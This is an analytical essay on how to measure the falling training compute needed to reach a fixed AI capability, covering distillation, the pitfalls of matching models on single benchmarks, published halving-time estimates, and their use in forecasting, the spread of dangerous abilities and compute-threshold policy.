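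Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, learned from explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that Orca took about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train and roughly matched ChatGPT, which took about ten times as much. They put the CEG at about 10, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 24 because ChatGPT's training compute is uncertain.

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by common estimates. If Orca's total included that, it would be about 25 times ChatGPT's, and the CEG would fall from 10 to 0.04. It is unreasonable to count all of GPT-4's training compute toward one small model, since OpenAI built GPT-4 for other purposes and many developers can learn from its outputs. The CEG of 10 is more relevant to a developer trying to catch up, but the developer could not have achieved that gain without a teacher model.

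The saving also does not apply at the frontier. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and distillation can reproduce it with 3 × 10²³. Applying that 33-fold gain to a new run of 10²⁵ FLOP would give an effective compute of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no existing model is capable enough to be the teacher for that run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a similar limit of efficiency measures in general. Reaching 50% on a benchmark could take less compute every year while the best attainable score stayed at 75%.

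Distillation can also make a gain look smaller than it is. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model partly on outputs from an early version of its reasoning model R1, and then built the released R1 on V3. Because V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, comparing it with the released R1 would probably understate the training's full benefit.

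## When a cheap model matches the score but not the original

An analyst who calculates a halving time treats the later, cheaper model as equal to the original, but usually knows only that both passed the same test. The cheaper model can match the original on the ability that the test measures and still fall short on others.

### Why one test always looks cheaper

Suppose the original model sets a level on each of k tests: L₁ on the first, L₂ on the second, and so on. Among all the models released so far, let C₁ be the least training compute of any model that reaches L₁. Let C_all be the least training compute of any model that reaches every level. A model that reaches every level also reaches L₁, so the search for C₁ covers every model in the search for C_all, and perhaps some others. Adding candidates can turn up a cheaper model but can't make the cheapest one more expensive. Therefore

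C₁ ≤ C_all.

The same is true of the other tests, so C_all is at least as large as the largest of C₁, …, Cₖ. It can be larger than all of them, because a different model may be the cheapest on each test.

Suppose the original took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 80 in mathematics, knowledge and coding. A year later, one model matches it in mathematics alone with 10²⁴ FLOP, and another matches it in all three with 4 × 10²⁴. The compute needed to match the original in mathematics fell tenfold, a halving time of 3.6 months, while the compute needed to match it in all three fell 2.5-fold, a halving time of 9.1 months.

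Averaging the test scores doesn't solve this, because a model that scores 95 in mathematics, 85 in coding and 60 in knowledge also averages 80. Any model that scores at least 80 in all three has an average of at least 80, so matching the average can never cost more than matching all three scores.

This result concerns the compute needed on a given date. Over time, that compute can still fall more slowly for one test than for all three. For example, if a specialised mathematics model had already scored 80 with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the original came out, the compute needed for mathematics would only have halved over the year. But if the original was the first model to reach any of the levels, both calculations start from its compute, and the compute needed for the single test falls at least as fast as for all three.

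### Lucky scores and specialists

Looking for the cheapest model that passes makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select models that scored well by chance. Suppose ten cheap models would each score 77 on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 200 questions, chance moves a score by about 3 points, so each model has roughly one chance in six of reaching the pass mark of 80. If their luck is independent, the probability that at least one passes is over 80%. That model would probably score about 77 on new questions. Models that answer the same questions share some of their luck, which lowers the probability but doesn't remove the problem.

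Searching for the cheapest model with a given score also favours specialists. A developer with little compute can devote most of it to mathematics, while one building a general assistant must also cover facts, languages, code and conversation. If two models have the same mathematics score, the cheaper one is more likely to come from a developer who left out some of these other subjects and skills.

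### How many abilities the scores contain

None of this would matter much if all abilities rose and fell together, and to a large extent they do. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 pre-trained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. It used principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to look for patterns in its index. The first component, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third emphasised mainly programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

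*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a strong general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and another that needed three factors to explain 82% on a different set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are not varied enough.

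The general factor explains less of the variation in newer and more varied tests. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham analysed benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores and filling in missing scores from similar models. The first component explained about half the variation. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham called the second component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

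These results are the best argument for trusting a match on one test. If most of the variation in scores reflects general ability, a model that equals the original in mathematics will usually be close to it in other areas, though the gap can still be large. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 between eight common benchmarks. Suppose scores on two tests correlate that strongly, and each has a standard deviation of 20 points across models. Among models with the same score on the first test, scores on the second still have a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.82²), or about 11 points.

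The general factor may also be weaker among models of similar ability than it looks across all models. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which raises the correlations. An analyst checking a match compares two models near the same level, so that difference between generations doesn't help predict whether they match on other tasks.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but the difference matters for catch-up. In the deep world, a developer who cheaply reproduces the mathematics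 score also reproduces the other abilities. In the contingent world, the developer gets only the abilities it trained for, so correlations among general-purpose models are weak evidence of what a cheap specialist can do.

Burnham treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Krakauer found another possible sign on four benchmarks, where the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024, but only 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, which is too few to confirm a change.

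### Equal ratings and the 97% figure

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT show how a matching score can mislead. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported the results in The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest training set had about 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of the best models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on more targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much better than its knowledge. Small models have improved a great deal since then, but raters can still mistake style for ability.

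Even when people's preferences are sound, models with similar preference ratings can have very different skills. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight underlying skills, including long-document comprehension, instruction following and graduate-level reasoning. They compared two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. Those ratings imply that people would prefer the first model about 51% of the time, but the two had very different skill profiles.

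Epoch AI credits DistilBERT with keeping 97% of BERT's abilities, but that figure is a ratio of two average scores on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks. DistilBERT averaged 77.0 and BERT 79.5, according to the original DistilBERT paper.

The student scored within a few points of BERT on most of the nine tasks. But on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 59.9 to BERT's 69.3. Guessing scores about 50, so the student lost roughly half of BERT's advantage over guessing. Its overall score, 97% of BERT's, therefore overstates how well it could replace BERT for that kind of inference.

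### Small models that match in mathematics

Two models from Sina Weibo, a Chinese internet company, show the same problem at a much higher level of ability. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that beat the original DeepSeek R1 on three mathematics contests. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that roughly equals DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters.

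| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 74.4 | 70.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | | | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 50.4 | 41.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 55.9 | 65.9 | | |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | | | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | | | 38.6 | 48.4 |
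| GPQA Diamond (science) | 46.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 82.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | | | 74.5 | 60.7 |

The small models fall well behind on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge as well as reasoning. Averaging scores across tests would hide most of this gap. VibeThinker-3B averages 80.2 over the ten tests that Xu and colleagues report for it, and DeepSeek V3.2 averages 81.7. The small model's 14-point lead on IFBench more than offsets its 12-point deficit on GPQA Diamond. The comparison is approximate, because the larger models' scores come from their developers' reports and public leaderboards.

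Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, has the opposite weakness in the same results. It scores 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, almost level with DeepSeek V3.2, but 73.6 on AIME 2026, over 20 points behind. An analyst choosing by AIME would pick VibeThinker-3B and one choosing by GPQA Diamond might pick the Phi model, but neither matches DeepSeek V3.2 on both tests.

The halving time depends heavily on which benchmark is used to match the models. VibeThinker-3B started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. If Alibaba trained that model on the 18 trillion tokens it used for Qwen2.5 generally, pre-training took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 12 times as much, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the experimental version that preceded V3.2. VibeThinker-3B came out about six and a half months after V3.2, so judged by AIME 2026 alone, the compute needed would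 have halved every 1.8 months. On GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker-3B still scores below V3.2, so the same pair gives no halving time.

That 12-fold gap is far smaller than the 200-fold gap in parameters, partly because DeepSeek V3.2 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The $7,800 price that Xu and colleagues give for VibeThinker-1.5B is also misleading, because it covers only post-training. Pre-training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This would cost roughly $225,000 at 40% of the chips' peak speed and the same rental price of $2 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the stronger models whose solutions VibeThinker learned from.

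VibeThinker-3B's mathematics and programming skills seem real. Xu and colleagues tested it on LeetCode programming contests from late April and May 2026, which were too recent for their questions to have leaked into older training data. It succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts, one more than GPT-5.2 and 12 more than Claude Opus 4.6. The attempts covered only 32 different problems, so the models' exact ranking means little, but a model that had only memorised old tests would not have done this well.

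Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers can fit into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. In one test, they had the model write 32 solutions to each problem, check the main claims in each, and choose the best-supported answer. Its HMMT score rose by 6 points, but its GPQA Diamond score rose by less than 3. This supports their suggestion, because a model can correct a faulty argument by thinking more, but it can't as easily supply a missing fact that way.

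Part of the gap seems to reflect what developers chose to train for, not just model size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, scores 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 10 points lower on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues do not claim that VibeThinker-3B can replace a large general model.

### Reliability and guessing

Two models can also have the same accuracy in the same subject but differ in reliability. Suppose one model always misses the same 3% of questions, while another misses a different, random 3% each time. Both score 97% on a single try. If every question is asked five times, the first model answers 97% of them correctly all five times, but the second does so for only 86%.

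Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores varied widely between runs of a test in which a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already ruled out. On an easy version that used images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With that much variation, a single run can make two models of different ability look equal.

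Accuracy also leaves out what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one guessed on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%, someone checking the answers would have 24 errors to find from the first model and two from the second.

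### How to check a match

An analyst can find out whether a cheaper model really matches the original by running further checks on both. Each margin below is an example of the largest shortfall that would still count as a match.

| Check | What to compare | Example margin |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | Accuracy on tests that played no part in finding the cheap model | 3 points |
| Reworded questions | Share of questions that the model gets right in every version | 3 points |
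| Several domains | Accuracy in each subject, without averaging | 3 points in each |
| Guessing | Wrong answers per 100 factual questions | 2 more |
| Long tasks | Share of tasks lasting several hours that the model completes | 5 points |

New tests reduce the effect of luck, because a model that scored 3 points too high by chance on the first test is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the next. They also help reduce any advantage from leaked questions or heavy practice for the first test. Both models should take the new tests under the same conditions, including the same tools and a stated limit on reasoning.

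Rewording should include changing the answer format. Haznitrama and colleagues asked models to complete patterns of symbols. Given eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off got 56% right and GPT-5 got 54%, so an analyst who used only the multiple-choice version would have called them equal. When the models had to write the answer themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

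Long tasks need a separate check because small differences in accuracy per step compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake 61% of the time, while a model at 98% does so only 36% of the time. A one-point difference well within the margin on short questions becomes a difference of about 25 points on the whole task.

The analyst should choose the tests and margins before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to drop a test the cheap model failed, or to widen a margin until it passes. But setting every margin to zero would be too strict, because a plainly stronger model could then fail to count as a match. In the results Xu and colleagues collected, Gemini 3 Pro beats DeepSeek V3.2 on eight of the nine tests with scores for both, often by a wide margin. On the ninth, AIME 2026, it is 2.5 points behind, which is less than one question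 on a 30-question exam.

The test must also have enough questions for the chosen margin. Suppose two equally good models answer the same 1,000 questions, and on 15% of them, one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.15/1,000), or about 1.2 points. To show with 95% confidence that the cheap model is no more than 3 points worse, it must trail by no more than 1 point on the test. With the same 15% on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the cheap model would have to score at least 1.5 points higher than the original to pass.

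Requiring a model to pass every check creates the opposite risk of rejecting a true match and overestimating the halving time. With 1,000 questions, an equal model has about a 79% chance of passing one such comparison, but a 31% chance of passing five independent ones. With 4,000 questions in each domain, it would almost always pass all five.

The analyst can then report the least compute needed to pass each test separately and the least needed to pass them all. If after a year no model has passed them all with half the original's compute or less, the halving time for the full list is more than 12 months so far, although this may only mean that nobody has tried to build such a model.

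## How far the halving time moves, and which definition to use

Published halving times for training compute range from about two months to about a year and a half. The table lists the main estimates by the quantity held fixed. "Mostly pre-training" means that the scores include some benefit from post-training, but the compute figures largely exclude post-training compute.

| Held fixed | Source | Period | Stages covered | Yearly fall in compute | Interval or range | Halving time (months) |
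|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Final training run | 1.7× | none given | 16 |
| ImageNet accuracy | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Final training run | 2.5× | 1.4 to 8× (95%) | 9 |
| GPT-2's performance | Two analyses cited by METR | since 2019 | Pre-training | 1.6 to 1.7× | none given | 16 to 18 |
| Perplexity | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5 to 64× (95%) | 8 |
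| MMLU score | Epoch AI | 2020–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 2 to 5× | none given | 5 to 12 |
| METR's time horizon | Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 1.9 to 37× (95%) | 6.6 |
| Composite index, from model families | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1 to 50× across families | 4.6 |
| Composite index, from capability bands | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | to 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 10× (median) | 2 to 400× across bands | 3.6 |
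| Composite index, from thresholds | MIRI | 2023–2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000× across thresholds | 2.9, 2.1 |

Leaving out post-training compute made little difference at first. OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth as much compute for reasoning training as GPT-4o used for pre-training. But Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Once a model's post-training takes as much compute as its pre-training, counting only pre-training understates its training compute by half.

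The period, the models and the statistical method change from row to row in the table, as well as the definition, so we can't conclude from it that broader measures of ability give faster rates. None of these studies calculates the rate for several quantities using the same models and years, so no one knows how much of the difference between 3× and 16× comes from the definition.

### What changes when only one choice changes

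*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the cleanest comparison. Its central estimate rises from 6× to 9× a year when the paper follows the most efficient recipes instead of the most capable models. The effect depends on which Llama family supplies the slope. The rate rises from 5× to 8× with the original Llama and from 20× to 30× with Llama 3.1, but stays at 4× with Llama 2.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come close to varying only the benchmark. They applied one method to six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new sets of results for model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each benchmark, they estimated a high but attainable score at each level of pre-training compute, then checked whether the curve still held for later models. For example, if 95% of early models score below the curve, about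 95% of later ones should too, unless the attainable score has risen.

On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable score kept rising. The same method can therefore show steady progress on one benchmark and hardly any on another. The check counts how many models score above the old curve, not how far above it they score, so its result can't be converted to a halving time.

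The period can matter even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the frontier of its capability index began rising faster in April 2024, going from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. If the scaling slope stayed at 0.168 and training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the compute needed for a fixed capability halved every 14 months before the break (a 1.8-fold fall each year) and every 3.2 months after it (13-fold). The break itself is uncertain, because the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

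The choice of family for the scaling slope changes the rate fivefold, from 4× to 20×. In the MIRI analysis, using a weighted mean instead of a median raises the rate from 16× to 57×. Both changes are larger than the one from 6× to 9×, which is the only change that clearly comes from the definition alone. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the definition may matter more than that.

Quite different measurements can also give similar halving times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three examples. Epoch AI's figure for training compute at a fixed performance has a halving time of 8 months. A guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a fourfold improvement a year gives 6 months. The third figure, 7½ months, is based on the price of running open-weight models. A fall in running prices doesn't confirm a fall in training compute, even if the two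 happen at the same speed.

A thousandfold reduction in the compute needed to reach a capability, from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²³ (about a third of what GPT-3 took), takes 6.3 years if the requirement falls 3× a year, 3.0 years at 10× and 1.7 years at 57×.

### Two attempts to combine the estimates

In the Epoch AI post, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, which corresponds to halving times of 12 months to 2.1 months. Unlike most estimates in the table, this one is meant to count all training compute, including post-training. Ho points out that several methods give fast rates and that a coincidence would be surprising.

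That is a good argument for "several times a year", but a weaker one for 10×. The methods share many of the same benchmark scores and compute estimates, so they can share errors. About half of the central estimates in the table are also 3.5× or less. Post-training may explain some of the difference. Multiplying the threefold rate for perplexity by Anthropic's informal threefold rate for post-training gives 9×, but Ho does not derive 10× this way, and separate gains often overlap. Ho also doesn't specify a test or a level, so no later model could show whether the guess was right. It is best read as one well-informed person's uncertain estimate, which Ho says might change from day to day.

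Tadepalli averages four published rates, each expressed as yearly growth in the logarithm of efficiency:

| What the rate measures | Growth a year | Equivalent yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open-weight models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for a fixed perplexity | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for a fixed ImageNet accuracy | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
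| The part of language models' efficiency gain that does not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, or 2.5× a year, a halving every 9 months. Running prices get the most weight because Tadepalli's model depends on inference compute, so the average is not a halving time for training compute.

The last row doesn't fit well with the others because it is only part of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports, while the other rows are totals. Using the paper's total of 2.23× a year would raise the average to 2.8×. One could also argue that the small figure deserves more weight, since Tadepalli holds compute fixed, and gains that depend on larger training runs might then stop. Averaging the two kinds of rate doesn't settle which one applies.

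The interval is also too narrow. Tadepalli calculates the spread by averaging the four studies' own uncertainties, so the disagreement between them doesn't widen it. The resulting 95% range is 1.5× to 7.5× a year, which excludes both the 1.1× in the last row and Ho's best guess of 10×.

The range matters because the model's conclusion changes within it. For AI research to accelerate by itself, efficiency must grow faster than research staff, which Tadepalli estimates grew about 2.4-fold a year. The average of 2.5× is just above that threshold, AlexNet's 1.7× is below it, and the composite index's 6× is well above it. In the simulations, research accelerated by itself in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty, and this would probably still hold with a wider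 interval, which would give efficiency even more influence on the result.

### The spread of a dangerous ability

Cheaper training lets more people reproduce existing abilities and helps the largest developers reach new ones. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. None of them can yet train a model with a certain ability. As efficiency improves, the large developer can do so first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the company has caught up, the same improvements have usually let the large developer train a more capable model.

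Suppose the large developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP and the company 10²⁴, and the ability would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If the compute required falls 3× a year, the developer reaches the ability after 2.1 years and the company after 6.3, which leaves 4.2 years to prepare for wider access. At 10× a year the delay is two years, and at 57× it is about 14 months. In practice, the developer's wait depends on frontier progress and the company's further delay depends on catch-up progress, so the two may happen at different rates.

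Other changes can lengthen or shorten the delay. Large developers have raised their budgets quickly, so they reach new abilities sooner. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But if a developer releases its model's parameters or someone steals them, other people can use the ability without training a model.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. This works less well where extra performance stops being useful, because smaller actors can then catch up completely. It may also fail where attack is easier than defence, which may be the case in biotechnology.

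For this question, we should hold fixed performance on a test of the dangerous ability itself, at the level that first caused concern. A general index could miss a narrow model that poses the same danger. For example, Pilz and colleagues mention that tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might help people design bioweapons. AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

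The test should allow tools, long reasoning and distillation, since people trying to cause harm could use all of them. Because it allows tools and long reasoning, the test should also record inference compute. *The Closing Window* notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. But a dangerous task that needs very long reasoning may still require a large cluster that governments can monitor.

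The MIRI estimates are the rates in the table closest to this definition, because they count distilled models and use each model's highest reasoning setting. A regulator could use 16× as a warning that access might spread quickly. But the estimates are still rates for general tests, so the regulator should not assume that a particular biological or cyber ability will follow the same trend.

### Forecasts of research progress

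A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI will advance needs the rate of frontier progress. The closest figure is the estimate of 0.3 units of capability a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At that rate, better methods and data alone would have taken about 3.5 years to produce the 1.05-unit improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The estimate's range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year gives 2 to 10 years. The improvement actually took about two and a half years, with help from much larger training budgets.

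Many forecasts instead multiply a catch-up rate by the growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5× a year from better hardware, 2.5× from more spending and 3× from better algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10× growth in effective compute. Replacing the 3× with the composite index's 6× would double the forecast, and replacing it with MIRI's 16× would give 60× a year.

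That substitution would be a mistake, because some catch-up comes from copying models that already exist. A forecast that multiplies these factors also assumes that better algorithms would help just as much if spending stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which capability rises in proportion to the quality of algorithms, A, only while A is smaller than training compute, T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until training compute increases, however much the algorithms improve.

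If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing. Real progress is unlikely to stop so abruptly, and researchers short of compute might focus on methods that help small training runs, as some academic groups already do. But anyone forecasting progress with fixed compute shouldn't use a rate measured while compute was growing quickly, unless they also explain why the gains would continue.

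### Replacing a product

A company deciding whether a cheaper model can replace its current one should hold usefulness fixed. It should test both models on a sample of its own work and count the time staff spend on corrections. A published halving time can suggest when to look for a replacement, but the company still has to run this test.

The company should also compare the total costs of training and inference. Tadepalli cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. Customers would then pay much less for the same ability, but a measure of training compute alone would show an increase. A developer expecting billions of requests may find the extra training worthwhile, but someone who will use the model only a few times won't.

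### Compute thresholds and safety policies

Legal thresholds have generally counted actual operations, with no multiplier for efficiency. Epoch AI describes the standard approach as adding up pre-training and post-training compute, then applying extra scrutiny above a set total. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, used this approach. When legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so the exact rules for counting the rest mattered less.

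The rules for counting training compute matter more now. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, while the executive order did not. For Microsoft's Phi-4, generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget. Existing rules usually leave out a teacher model's training, and they omit the compute behind reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A compute total also gives reasoning training no extra weight, although that training can have a large effect for little compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, while o1 at its high setting scored 77%.

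A threshold in effective compute would try to account for such gains, but it would be hard to enforce, because whether a model crossed it could depend on the test used. Raw compute is easier to estimate before training, audit afterwards and compare between companies. The more practical approach is to use raw compute to decide which models need close attention, lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and test those models directly for dangerous abilities. Specialised or distilled models that fall below the threshold still need separate tests.

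Under its safety policy, a company could use effective compute to decide when to repeat its tests, but the schedule would then depend on the assumed rate of efficiency gain. Suppose the policy requires new tests after every fourfold increase, and the company's training compute grows fivefold a year. If the company counts only actual compute, it must test about every 10 months. Adding an efficiency gain of 3× a year shortens this to 6 months, and 57× shortens it to 3 months. Anthropic's informal threefold estimate for post-training is therefore a weak basis for such a schedule. Testing at fixed dates as well would protect against an efficiency estimate that is too low.

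### What an estimate should report

A single yearly rate can't be converted from one definition to another. To recalculate it, other researchers need the underlying models and choices. Scher published the data and code for the MIRI analysis, so anyone can change the thresholds, remove a model or substitute a different compute estimate. A published estimate should include:

- The exact tests and their versions, the level that counts as a match, and each model's score on every test.
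- The prompt format, tools and reasoning limit for each model, along with the number of tokens it used and the inference compute, if known.
- Each model's release date and training compute, with pre-training and post-training listed separately and an error range for any outside estimate.
- Any teacher models or synthetic data, and how much compute they took.
- The rule for choosing models, including whether specialised and distilled models count and whether the trend follows the most capable models or the most efficient recipes.
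- The measured fall in compute and its start and end dates, before anyone converts it to a yearly rate.
- The scaling curve, if the estimate uses one, with the models behind it and the range of compute they cover.
- The results at other levels and over other periods, and with each influential model left out.
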